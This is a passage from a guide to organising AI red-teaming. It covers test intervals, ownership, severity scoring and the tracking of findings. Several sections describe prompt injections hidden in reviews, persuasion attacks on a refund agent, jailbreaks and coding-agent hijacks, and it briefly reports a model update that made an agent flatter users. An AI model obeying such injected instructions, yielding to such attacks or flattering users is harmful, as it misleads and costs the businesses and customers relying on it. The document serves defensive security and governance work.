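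A more serious problem is that the formula assumes each campaign has an independent chance of finding each weakness. If that chance is 50%, only about 6% of weaknesses remain after four campaigns. But if the team always finds the same half and misses the rest, perhaps because nobody on it speaks the customers' second language, half remain however often it tests. The average detection rate is 50% in both cases. For the payments agent, the cheapest interval for this team would be 73 days rather than 30, because repeating the campaign would not uncover the weaknesses it misses. The company should spend the money saved on testers who work differently.

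The formula also assumes that weaknesses appear at random times, but many arrive with a new release. Suppose all of them did, and the company released a new version of the payments agent every 30 days. Testing each version just before launch would take the same number of campaigns as a monthly schedule that ignored the releases, but would cut the average time before a weakness is discovered from 45 days to about 30.

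Attackers also adapt, so harm doesn't build up steadily over the year. Suppose attackers discover each new weakness in the payments agent after three days and steal everything they can that night. A monthly campaign has a 10% chance of taking place during those three days and, if it does, a 50% chance of finding the weakness. It would give a warning in time in only about 5% of cases, and the company would still have to act before the theft. Even weekly campaigns would be a poor defence.

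Finally, the formula recommends the same interval for a steady loss of $1 million a year and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $1 billion, because the expected harm is the same. But the larger loss could destroy the company, and its victims may be people who never agreed to the risk.

Engineers sometimes use a different rule for such cases. *Joint Optimization of Opportunistic Predictive Maintenance and Multi-location Spare Part Inventories* (2018) sets the next inspection early enough to keep the probability of failure before it below a fixed limit. If a catastrophic weakness appears once every ten years on average, and a company accepts a 1% chance that one will appear between tests, the interval is:

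T = −ln(1 − 0.01) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 0.1 years, or about 37 days

This rule is stricter than the cost formula because it has no square root. If such weaknesses become ten times as common, the company has to test ten times as often. The rule assumes that each test finds everything. The 1% can be misleading because it applies to each interval separately. Over a full year, the chance that a catastrophic weakness appears is about 9.5% whether the company tests monthly or daily, because testing can shorten the time a weakness lasts but can't stop one from appearing.

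### When to test every change or withhold the system

Testing on every change makes sense when tests are cheap and changes are frequent. Suppose an automated run costs $300, including the time to review its results, and finds only one weakness in five. The formula then gives an interval of about two days for the payments agent, so it is simpler to run the test on every change and every night. The same inputs give about a month for the notes summariser. These intervals assume the automated test is the only one, so a company that also holds campaigns could run it somewhat less often.

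A company can also test when warning signs appear. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) describes inspecting a structure when its estimated probability of failure or a sensor reading passes a threshold. For a single component, simple rules like this did about as well as far more complicated planning methods. The shop could likewise start a short campaign if refunds rose suddenly, without waiting for the next quarter.

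IMDA recommends a lighter review for minor changes, such as "prompt refinements", and a full review for new models or greater autonomy. That saves effort, but an edit to Grok's instructions caused its extremist posts. Even the lighter review should therefore include the automated tests.

Testing, however frequent, is not enough if a single failure would be intolerable. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues from a formal model that when a harm is irreversible and larger than a company can accept, neither detecting it nor trying to reverse it is sufficient, so the company must prevent the action. It can deny the agent permission or send the action through a separate process that has its own authorisation and involves no AI agent. For clinical AI and the control of infrastructure, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) would also require a formal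 safety analysis, independent red teaming and, where applicable, a regulator's approval in advance.

Preventing the worst actions often costs less than testing for them. Suppose a limit in the payment software allowed the payments agent to make only small transfers, which reduced the expected harm per weakness from $1 million to $100,000 a year. The cheapest testing interval would rise from 30 days to about 94. If repairs still took 90 days, the total yearly cost of campaigns and expected harm would fall from about $983,000 to $204,000. No change to the testing schedule could save that much, because $493,000 of the original cost comes from slow repairs.

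The company may not have to withhold the whole system, or withhold it for long. IMDA reports that when Singapore's government technology agency introduced AI coding assistants in October 2025, it first limited them to its own staff and lower-risk systems, and blocked connections to outside tools while it prepared further controls. The owner of a payments agent could begin with transfers that a person approves, then let the agent make small ones alone after several red-teaming campaigns. If a later test finds a serious weakness, the company can withdraw that permission the same day and restore it after the repair. This would make the 90 days of repair far less dangerous, though still inconvenient.

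## Who should own the work?

A company can withdraw an agent's permission on the day of a bad test result only if someone has the authority to do so and knows the decision is theirs. Sinha and colleagues report that AI red teams often have no explicit arrangements for accountability. Conventional security teams usually agree with the host organisation in advance what the attackers must not touch, who will hear about a weakness and how soon someone should deal with it.

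### Four separate roles

Somebody has to commission the tests by choosing the target and date and paying for the campaign. Testers then attack the system, engineers repair it, and somebody decides whether the company can accept any remaining risk. At the shop, the operations director might commission the tests and an outside firm might attack the refund agent. The team that built the agent would repair it, and the finance director would decide whether the shop can accept a few improper refunds.

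Companies often combine these roles, and some combinations do more harm than others. Testers can suggest useful repairs because they understand the weakness, but if they also make the repair, someone else should retest it. Engineers who commission tests of their own product can steer testers away from the parts they are least sure about. The worst combination is probably a manager who has to launch the product on time and can also accept its remaining risks. A repair could delay the launch by a month, so that manager has a reason to sign off on the risk instead.

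The person who accepts a risk also needs authority over whatever the company could lose. The finance director can accept some improper refunds because the money is the shop's own. But the leaky order lookup exposes customers' addresses, so someone responsible for customers' privacy should decide whether to accept that risk. The law may not allow the shop to accept it at all.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or worked closely with those who did. In several of the organisations, the same people attacked and defended. One interviewee's routine started with reading about new threats and ended with a report recommending improvements. Ren and colleagues attribute this overlap partly to tight resources and the need to adapt continuously. But another interviewee said that red teamers who know how the developers trained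 a model look for faults in predictable places.

### What the named owner does

The named owner answers for the whole testing programme without filling all four roles. The owner can commission the tests and may even lead the testers, but engineers should make the repairs, and a senior manager outside the programme should accept any remaining risk. Otherwise, the owner could close an awkward finding simply by accepting it. The owner's main duties are to:

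- keep an inventory of the company's AI systems and a schedule of their tests;
- report findings to senior managers unedited;
- chase repairs until a retest confirms them or someone with authority accepts the risk;
- stop an unsafe release, or take the decision to someone who can.

The inventory is hard to keep complete because a finance department, for example, might buy accounting software without realizing that its payments agent counts as AI. The inventory should also record which systems use the same rented model, since a weakness in that model could affect all of them.

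*From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a rule for unedited reporting. It is meant for red teams that test the assumptions behind a company's AI strategy, but it would also work well for teams that test deployed systems. Managers may correct factual errors, but they may not delete, soften or rewrite findings, and they respond separately. The team can also report any refusal of access as a finding. Nobody has yet tested Janssen's design across organisations, but the rule is easy to adopt. The owner can still write a one-page summary for directors, as long as the directors also receive the testers' own report.

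The power to stop a release matters most when the evidence is incomplete. Some testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, and an owner with the power to pause the launch could have asked for a few more days of testing.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* describes one such arrangement at an e-commerce platform. A senior programme manager owns the red-teaming protocols, periodically reviews whether the company's controls are still current, and reports to leadership on the health of its red teaming. Others do much of the work. A research scientist chooses areas of concern for the red team, one compliance lead tracks findings through tickets and quarterly reports, and another rates the severity of failures.

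A committee could share the owner's duties, but each member might assume that another was following up on a late repair. Similarly, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) advises AI companies against splitting the ultimate responsibility for managing risk between executives, because doing so can dilute responsibility.

### Do companies listen to their red teams?

The interviews by Ren and colleagues suggest that some companies want a red team but don't want it to find much. Red teaming often started only after engineers had built the software (11 interviewees) and occasionally just before public release (4). At that stage, a serious finding can require expensive changes and delay the launch. On the fifth day of testing, one tester's boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

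Another team testing weather-forecasting software paused sensors connected to the AI system and made the system produce false disaster reports. Managers at first thought the reports might be entertaining enough to promote the product on social media, but later angrily ordered the team to stop its attacks. According to the tester, the defenders had no way to fix the weakness.

Many red teamers were also junior. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience of red teaming. One government project had six junior red teamers and 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern would need unusual confidence to tell a senior engineer that the product wasn't ready.

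The study can't show how common these problems are. The sample is small and comes from one country, several interviewees were university researchers, and the team recruited some participants through earlier ones. But interviews are one of the few ways to learn about a boss's hint, which is unlikely to appear in a company's records. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies and also found uneven organisational support and limited training. The review covers responsible-AI work in general, so it supports the broader pattern more than the details about red teams.

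### Where should the owner sit?

Banking regulators have a principle that addresses this problem, called "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts who can also get things changed. US regulators set it out in their 2011 guidance on the risks of financial models, where it depended on incentives, competence and influence. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators, replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026 but kept the principle. Challengers now need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. The six junior red teamers may well have had the expertise, but they probably had little standing.

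The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, is not enforceable and excludes generative and agentic AI. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that regulators still planned to request information about both in July 2026. Even with these limits, the three conditions are a sensible test of where to put the owner of a red-teaming programme.

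Schuett applies another idea from banking, the three lines of defence, to AI developers. The first line is the people who build the product and manage its risks. The second line, made up of risk managers, compliance staff and others, helps the first and challenges its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which independently tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs. In Schuett's version, research and product leads belong to the first line, and a chief risk officer in the second is the single point of accountability for the risk-management process. Internal audit can bring in a red team to check whether the other two lines have missed anything.

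In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics say that second-line staff may be too close to the people who make the profits, lack the skill to challenge them, and not realise that they see only what first-line staff choose to show them. The model is therefore more useful for spotting conflicts of interest than for proving that a company is well run.

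The table compares five possible homes for the owner. The ratings are judgements, and companies will differ.

| Home | Closeness to the system | Freedom from launch pressure | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | Very close; hears about most changes first | Very little | The owner's boss also wants the launch |
| Security | Close to the software, tools and permissions | Moderate | May overlook harmful replies that involve no break-in |
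| Safety research | Close to the model | Moderate, but less if the team also trains the model | May prefer new research to routine retests; few deployers have such a team |
| Risk or compliance | Distant | Considerable | May lack the skill to question engineers |
| Internal audit | Most distant | Greatest | Cannot independently audit a programme that it runs |

In most companies, the security or risk department should own red-teaming, with an owner who reports to an executive outside the product team. Security suits the refund agent because many of its worst failures involve tools and permissions. A bank with a payments agent may already have a strong risk department and could put the owner there, provided it also hires people who can understand an attack. Internal audit should check the programme from outside. The new banking guidance has a similar division, in which internal auditors generally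 evaluate the work of model validators without repeating it.

The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators consider the rigour of a review more important than the reviewers' place in the organisation, so a skilled owner in security may do better than a more independent one who can't follow the engineers' explanations. Janssen lists warning signs that apply in any department, including managers being able to narrow the scope after commissioning the work and the team having a financial interest in the project going ahead.

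### What laws and codes require

The EU Code comes closest to requiring this arrangement, although it applies only to developers that sign it. Commitment 8 in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) divides responsibility for severe risks into four parts: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A developer can meet this requirement by assigning them as follows:

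- A board committee or other independent body oversees the work.
- Executives who run research or product development own the risks and manage them.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work, and must not also run research or product development.
- A chief audit executive or similar person assures the board that the system is adequate.

The Code's division of responsibilities is essentially the three-lines model with a board committee above it. Smaller companies can use simpler versions. Signatories must give the people who hold these responsibilities suitable staff, money, information and computing power. The Code uses "ownership" to mean managing the risk itself, so the named owner of a testing programme is more like the executive who monitors that work.

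New York's RAISE Act became weaker on this point as it went through the legislature. The first draft, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required large developers to designate senior staff to ensure compliance, and required an outside auditor to assess whether those staff had real power. The version the governor signed in December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), kept the requirement for senior staff but dropped the one for an auditor.

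The final version also dropped the senior staff. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a large developer to describe its "internal governance practices" and name three contacts to receive the government's enquiries. The governor signed this version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A contact who answers enquiries may have no influence over a launch, so a developer could meet this requirement without giving anyone the authority that a named owner needs.

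White House memorandum M-25-21 requires each US federal agency to have a chief AI officer. This official promotes the use of AI and can also waive a required safeguard for a high-impact system if they give written reasons. These two roles are better kept separate, although the written reasons at least show who made the decision.

None of these rules specifically requires an owner for red teaming, and none applies to the shop. Most deployers will have to create the position even though no law requires it.

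### When a deployer rents the model

The shop's named owner can't order the AI company to repair its model. Both companies can often do something about a finding, but seldom the same thing:

| Finding | What the shop can do | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The order lookup reveals strangers' addresses | Repair it completely | Nothing |
| A customer talks the agent into an excessive refund | Enforce the limit in the payment software | Make the model harder to persuade |
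| The agent obeys instructions hidden in a customer review | Restrict what the agent reads and does | Train the model to resist such instructions |
| The model gives harmful answers to disguised requests | Add a filter or change models | Retrain the model or improve its safeguards |
| A model update makes the agent flatter customers | Adjust its instructions or return to the old version, if available | Correct or withdraw the update |

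The shop can reduce the harm in every row, so it remains responsible after reporting a finding to the developer. The Federal Reserve takes a similar view of models that banks buy from vendors. A bank may never see the vendor's code or data, but it should still seek to understand the model, have someone validate it and monitor its results.

A good contract would make the shop less dependent on the developer's goodwill. It should include:

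- written permission to attack the model through the shop's product;
- a named contact for findings, with a deadline for a reply;
- notice before the model changes, even if its name stays the same;
- access to the old version for long enough to compare it with the new one;
- prompt warning of serious incidents and new attacks that could affect the product;
- an agreement on when either company may publish a weakness.

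A small shop probably can't negotiate all this with a large AI company. It can instead choose a developer whose standard terms include advance notice and fixed model versions, and rely more on limits in its own software. It should also check who pays if something goes wrong. The first draft of the RAISE Act would have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability under the Act to its customers, but the final law has no such rule.

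The EU Code helps a little with notice of model changes. Under one commitment, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, developers keep their model documentation up to date and give relevant information to companies that build on the model. Developers must also send updated safety reports to the EU's AI Office within five business days of approving them. Neither commitment guarantees the shop advance warning, so its contract has to require it.

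Inside the shop, that warning should go straight to the named owner, who arranges the retest, and to the engineers who maintain the agent. It should also go to anyone who accepted a risk because of the old model's test results, since that reason may no longer hold. A notice sent only to the purchasing department could easily go unread until after the update.

The shop should also tell the developer about major changes in how it uses the model, such as letting its agent close customers' accounts as well as issue refunds. The developer might not otherwise find out, and if it has signed the EU Code, such changes can require it to update its safety report.

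### Could a named owner make things worse?

After a serious failure, executives may be tempted to blame the owner of the testing programme. The best protection is a record of who made each decision. If the owner reported a weakness in January and the finance director accepted it, the finance director should answer for that choice. The owner also needs a direct line to the chief executive or the board, and only they should be able to dismiss the owner or cut the owner's pay. The EU Code counts it as a sign of a healthy risk culture if a developer doesn't retaliate against staff who report severe risks to the authorities. That example doesn't cover internal reports, so a company needs its own rule to protect people who make them. An owner who skips a test or hides a finding still deserves the blame.

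Judging by the interviews in China, the owner's lack of power may be a more immediate problem. The owner should be able to pause a release for a short, fixed period, perhaps five working days. Only a named executive should be able to override the pause, and only in writing. The pause needs a time limit because delays cost money, and an owner who blocked every release would soon lose that authority.

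The owner also needs a budget that the product manager can't cut. It has to pay for the campaigns, automated tests and the owner's salary. Small companies could make ownership a part-time job, but someone who has to fit the testing around a product launch will probably put it off.

It is harder to stop everyone else from treating safety as the owner's problem. Schuett describes a similar criticism of the three-lines model, that several layers of responsibility can create a false sense of security because nobody is really in charge. A single owner avoids some of that confusion, but engineers may still become less careful once they know someone else will test their work. The interview studies don't measure whether this happens.

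A company can limit the danger by keeping the owner's job narrow. The owner is responsible for testing the right systems and reporting the results honestly, while product managers remain responsible for making products safe. The cost of repairs should come out of the product budget, and late repairs should count against the product manager at the next performance review. Engineers should be free to switch off a dangerous function without the owner's approval. Testers should be able to go directly to internal audit or the board if they think the owner has suppressed a finding.

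## How should a finding be tracked until it is fixed?

The named owner needs to know where each finding stands in order to follow up on repairs. A shared list is enough, as long as each finding has a deadline and one person's name beside it. Deciding when to close a finding is harder, because a repair often makes an attack on an AI system less effective without stopping it completely.

### From report to closure

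Suppose a tester discovers on 12 January that the refund agent sometimes refunds customers who have kept the goods. The shop lets the agent pay once a customer has posted a parcel, and a customer can sometimes get the money by lying about the parcel. The table shows how this finding is tracked, using invented dates and figures.

| Date | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Report | The tester gets 3 improper refunds in 10 tries |
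| 13 January | Reproduction | A second tester writes 40 variations of the attack, shows the engineers 20 and withholds 20. With 10 tries each, the withheld ones succeed 60 times in 200 (30%) |
| 14 January | Severity, assignment, deadline | The owner rates the finding high and gives it to the engineer who maintains the refund function, due 13 February. Until then, staff approve every refund on goods that haven't arrived |
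| 21 January | First fix: a new instruction in the system prompt | The original wording now fails every time, but the withheld variations succeed 36 times in 200 (18%) |
| 4 February | Second fix: a filter for suspicious requests | The withheld variations succeed 4 times in 200 (2%), but the agent now refuses 9% of honest requests, up from 2% |
| 11 February | Third fix: the payment software requires a carrier's scan for refunds above $50, and the filter covers only smaller ones | Above $50, none of 300 attempts succeeds. Up to $50, 6 in 300 do (2%). Wrongful refusals fall to 3% |
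| 12 February | Regression test, risk acceptance | The attacks join the library, and the finance director accepts the remaining risk until 13 May |
| 2 April | Reopening | The AI company releases a new model version, and attacks on small refunds succeed 22 times in 200 (11%) |

Three successes in ten tries could come from a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The second tester's 200 attempts narrow that range and show that someone other than the finder can reproduce the attack, which the engineer will have to do.

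The finding goes to one engineer for the same reason the programme has one owner. The temporary approval rule is at least as important as the deadline, because with the rule in place from the third day, a slow repair mainly takes up the shop's staff time.

Engineers can mark a finding as ready for a retest, but only testers should confirm the repair. If engineers had been able to confirm it themselves, they would have closed the finding after nine days, when the first fix blocked the tester's exact wording but the attack still worked 18% of the time.

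The finance director's acceptance covers only refunds up to $50. It lapses early if the model changes or anyone raises the limit, so the April update reopens the finding. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), auditors check whether a company has a formal process for accepting deferred repairs and whether vendors must prove that they resolved an issue. For the shop, that would mean asking the AI company for test results as well as assurances.

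### Scoring severity

The refund finding would not be rated "high" under every published scheme for scoring AI flaws. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) introduced one of the first. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data, or take privileged actions in another user's name, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click on something, the rating drops one level to "important". If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft treats the problem as a content issue and assesses it separately. Getting a model to reveal its system prompt is out of scope.

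The improper refund fits none of these categories, because the customer acts in their own name and takes the shop's money. But hidden text in a product review would be critical if it made the agent send out a stranger's address.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, has a numerical scheme for AI agents. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced its latest version in March. OWASP starts with the flaw's score on CVSS, the standard ten-point scale for ordinary software, and raises it according to how much freedom the agent has:

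score = [B + (10 − B) × (F ÷ 10) × E] × M

- B is the CVSS score.
- F is the total for ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, tools and memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1.
- E is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated a working attack and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical.
- M is 1 if protections are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong.

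Suppose the refund finding has a CVSS score of 5.3. The agent gets full marks for autonomy and for acting on ordinary language, and half marks for five other features, so F is 4.5:

score = [5.3 + 4.7 × 0.45 × 0.97] × 1 ≈ 7.4

That score falls in the high band, which runs from 7.0 to 8.9. If staff approved every refund, the autonomy mark would fall to zero and the score to 6.9, the top of the medium band. OWASP recommends restrictions like this when the agent's freedom adds much more to the score than the original flaw does.

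The formula has no term for the attack success rate, so rates of 30% and 2% give the same score unless the assessor changes M. Even the strongest protections can lower a score by only a third. OWASP calls this limit provisional and sets it because it believes no protection can fully remove the risk from an agent's freedom. As a result, an improper refund that the payment software had made impossible would still score 4.9, in the medium band. The scheme can help to rank new findings, but it can't determine when to close them. It also may not rank the worst ones well. Six of OWASP's first seven worked examples are rated critical and the other falls 0.1 short, although OWASP chose serious cases and assumed no protections.

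Anthropic has published a draft scheme for assessing jailbreaks that help with hacking. Its four criteria, according to Quartz (2026), are how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to discover. The first criterion compares the jailbreak with tools that attackers already have. Anthropic's example, reported by IT Brief New Zealand, is the software flaw Log4Shell. A model that helped an attacker find the flaw before it became public would have given them a great advantage, but the same help is worth nothing now because ordinary scanners can find it.

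Under Anthropic's scheme, a finding's severity rating can therefore drop without any repair. This is a sensible way to direct effort, but the owner should record the reason for each rating change so that nobody mistakes a lower rating for a fix.

The schemes disagree most about jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gets useful hacking advice out of a chatbot could be among the most severe findings under Anthropic's draft, while Microsoft's table would class it as a content issue. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain that developers often grade jailbreaks by unpublished rules, so one company's top-severity finding might barely interest another. Both work at organisations that study AI safety, and Gleave's tests models for developers, so they have a stake in better reporting channels. But the differences between the published schemes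 make their complaint believable.

The shop could rate each of its own findings by the worst realistic loss and whether anyone can reverse it, then use the success rate to decide how urgent the repair is. The refund finding would rate high because a customer could repeat the attack, even though each loss is small.

### When is a weakness fixed?

In ordinary software, an engineer can often correct the faulty code and show that the attack no longer works. For example, once the shop's order lookup checks that an order belongs to the customer asking about it, nobody can get a stranger's address by typing in an order number. A model's behaviour rarely depends on one line of code, so the shop needs a definition of "fixed" that covers attacks that still work occasionally.

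The risk from a 2% success rate depends on how many tries an attacker gets. At a 30% success rate, two independent tries give an attacker a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once, while at 2% it takes 35. If the shop passes customers to a member of staff after three refused requests, an attacker has only about a 6% chance of succeeding before the handover. Without such a limit, a program could make 35 tries in a few minutes.

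An average can also hide one wording that works well. On 4 February, four of the 200 attempts succeeded. If all four used the same wording, it worked 4 times in 10, and anyone who found it could keep using it. Testers should therefore report the success rate for each wording as well as the average.

Fixes can also harm honest customers. Suppose the agent receives 1,000 honest and 20 dishonest refund requests a week. Compared with no fix, the filter of 4 February prevents five or six improper refunds a week, worth at most about $1,120. It also turns away 70 more honest customers, which could easily cost the shop more than it saves. Testers who ran only attacks would have considered the filter a success, so every retest should also include legitimate requests.

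The shop should decide what counts as fixed before the engineers start work, so that nobody can adjust the standard to suit the result. For the refund finding, it might require that 300 attempts in a row fail, using withheld variations, and that wrongful refusals rise by at most one percentage point. If the attempts are independent, 300 failures show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%. The third fix meets this standard for refunds above $50 but not for smaller ones, so those need a risk acceptance. The standard for a leak of customers' addresses should be stricter and require a control outside the model to block it.

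### Choosing between kinds of fix

The table compares four common kinds of fix. The times are rough estimates.

| Fix | Time needed | What tends to go wrong | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction | Minutes to hours | A different wording gets round it, or it interferes with other instructions | A temporary measure, or a low-risk fault |
| Filter | Hours to weeks | Adapted attacks get through, and it blocks some honest requests | A recognisable family of attacks |
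| Retraining | Weeks or more, usually by the developer | The model resists old attacks better than new ones, and its other behaviour may change | A weakness that affects many products |
| Removal of a permission | Often the same day | The agent becomes less useful, and staff take over some of its work | Any action that could do serious harm |

An instruction can help more than the refund example suggests, as the warning Google added to Gemini's instructions did. But the attack's designers had not adapted it to the warning in that test, and a determined attacker would do so.

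Engineers can now build a jailbreak filter from very few examples. In *Rapid Response*, a 2024 paper, Peng and colleagues had an AI model generate many variants of each observed jailbreak, then trained a filter on them. With one example of each kind of attack, their best filter cut the success rate of similar attacks more than 240-fold and that of less similar ones more than 15-fold.

In 2026, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its launch, after Amazon researchers found a way round the model's safeguards. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic added a filter that blocks more than 99% of attempts to use that technique, and then restored the service. That figure doesn't measure how well the filter blocks other attacks or how many legitimate requests it blocks.

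Google has argued that jailbreaks don't suit ordinary disclosure programmes because fixing them requires long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They are probably right about known classes of attack, but a filter doesn't remove the model's underlying weakness, and doing so may well take the long-term work Google describes.

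For the shop, it is usually best to restrict the agent first and improve the model's behaviour afterwards. The carrier's scan did more than either earlier fix because refunds above $50 no longer depended on the customer's story. The scan also needs less retesting when the AI company updates the model.

### How many findings get repaired?

The most detailed repair figures come from Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests. The Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 of Cobalt's tests, carried out over five years at nearly 3,000 organisations. Customers had resolved 38% of the high-risk findings from tests of AI applications, the lowest share for any type of test, though up from 21% a year earlier. In AI tests, 32% of findings were high risk, compared with 12% across all tests. At those rates, about 20 of every 100 findings from AI tests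 would be high risk and unresolved.

The typical organisation resolved 86% of its high-risk findings of all kinds. This is only roughly comparable with the 38%, which describes a pool of findings rather than a typical organisation. An unresolved finding isn't necessarily neglected, because the organisation may have accepted the risk or blocked the attack in another way.

Cobalt's data don't fully support its marketing. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) says that two out of three high-risk AI vulnerabilities go unresolved, but if customers resolved 38%, then 62% went unresolved, which is closer to three in five. Cobalt also emphasises that organisations with continuous testing programmes were 4.5 times as likely to resolve critical findings within three days. But it sells such programmes, and well-run companies may be better at both testing and repair.

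The fastest organisations resolved half of their high-risk findings within 10 days, while the slowest tenth took 249 days. Both groups started with about the same share of serious findings, so the main difference was what they did after receiving the report.

Figures for ordinary software suggest that it matters who receives a finding. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's role in finding software vulnerabilities, reports that Google fixed Chrome flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026, down from 50 days in 2020–2023. But when researchers sent reports in bulk to third-party maintainers, the maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws. One bulk-reporting project had reported 2,118 flaws by November 2026, and maintainers had fixed 506. A company that sends all the results of a large automated red-teaming tool to a small engineering team could end up with a similar backlog.

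Some AI findings stay open because the vendor doesn't consider them flaws. Piao, Li and Woods examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). They found no public reporting channel at 36% of the vendors, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data through an AI system accepted reports of it, but of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks, only three accepted reports of those.

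Vendors gave several reasons for refusing reports, including that the behaviour was expected, had no clear effect on security or couldn't be reproduced consistently. Google said that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", and OpenAI said that problems with a model's safety can't be fixed directly. The shop's AI company would therefore probably accept a report that the agent had revealed another customer's data, but it might reject a report that a customer had talked the agent into giving a refund.

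Piao and colleagues studied written policies, which don't always match what vendors do. The coding company Cursor, for example, fixed a prompt injection even though its policy doesn't mention AI flaws. Of the vendors whose policies did mention AI, 65% committed to a response time, compared with 31% of the others.

### Why outsiders can't follow many repairs

Ordinary software flaws often get a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue. Users can look up the number to see which versions are affected, and researchers can compare how long different vendors take to fix flaws.

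Many AI flaws never get a CVE number. Under a policy published in November 2025, OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software that it distributes, but not to flaws on its own servers (OpenAI, 2025). The policy doesn't cover jailbreaks or other problems with a model's behaviour. These exclusions make some sense, because a repair on OpenAI's servers reaches every user at once, with nothing to install. But a shop that had added a filter or accepted a risk because of such a flaw would have no public record of when the flaw was fixed.

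The gap also affects software that customers install themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes flaws that let attackers hijack coding agents and steal passwords and keys. Anthropic paid the researcher $100, Microsoft's GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed amount, but none issued a public warning or a CVE number, so people using older versions had no way to know about the flaws. Practice may be improving. According to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026), Anthropic assigned a CVE number to a later flaw in its coding agent, Claude Code.

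Reward programmes don't necessarily make repairs more visible. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for reproducible safety problems that fall outside its security programme. But OpenAI and Anthropic both require people who report jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons to keep their findings confidential, and Anthropic's rules cover even weaknesses it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the need for secrecy until a repair is ready, but they want an independent body to publish how long each developer takes to fix jailbreaks, which outsiders currently can't calculate.

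A system called FLARE-AI could eventually help by sending one report to every organisation that a flaw affects (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). Carnegie Mellon University, whose CERT Coordination Center has handled software flaws for decades, says the center can give reported AI flaws CVE numbers and publish notes about them. When FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports. For now, the shop should keep its own record of each flaw it reports to the AI company and retest it after every update, whether or not the company announces a fix.

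### Which measures are useful?

The age of the oldest open severe findings is probably the most useful measure, because common averages can hide long delays. If engineers fix nine severe findings in 10 days each and leave a tenth open for 300 days, the mean repair time is still 10 days, since it counts only completed repairs. The Cyentia Institute recommends the half-life, the time an organisation takes to resolve half of its high-risk findings, but that would also be about 10 days. The owner should therefore list the oldest findings individually.

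The reopening rate is the share of closed findings that come back. If the shop closed 20 findings last year and 3 have reopened, the rate is 15%. A high rate often means that engineers are blocking particular wordings, or that testers are closing findings after too few attempts. A rate of zero may mean that the repairs work, or that nobody reruns the old attacks. The owner should separate reopenings caused by a model update, like the one in April, from those caused by a poor repair.

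Any overdue risk acceptance needs attention because nobody currently has permission to leave the weakness open. The owner should also count renewals. If the finance director extends the same 90-day acceptance four times, the company has tolerated the weakness for more than a year under a decision that was meant to be temporary.

The total number of findings is a poor measure. It rises when the company hires better testers or records ten versions of one weakness separately, and falls when people stop looking. Participants in a forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which runs the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, similarly said that more vulnerabilities do not automatically mean greater risk. A manager who rewards product teams for having few findings gives them a reason to resist testing.

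The percentage of findings closed can mislead too, since a team could reach 95% by fixing 19 trivial faults and leaving one serious fault open. Average severity is no better, and OWASP warns against averaging its scores because the step from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10.

Senior managers may also get overly optimistic reports on any of these measures. In the survey that accompanied Cobalt's data, 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of the people doing the work agreed. Directors should therefore see the actual list of overdue severe findings, with the dates and the person responsible for each.

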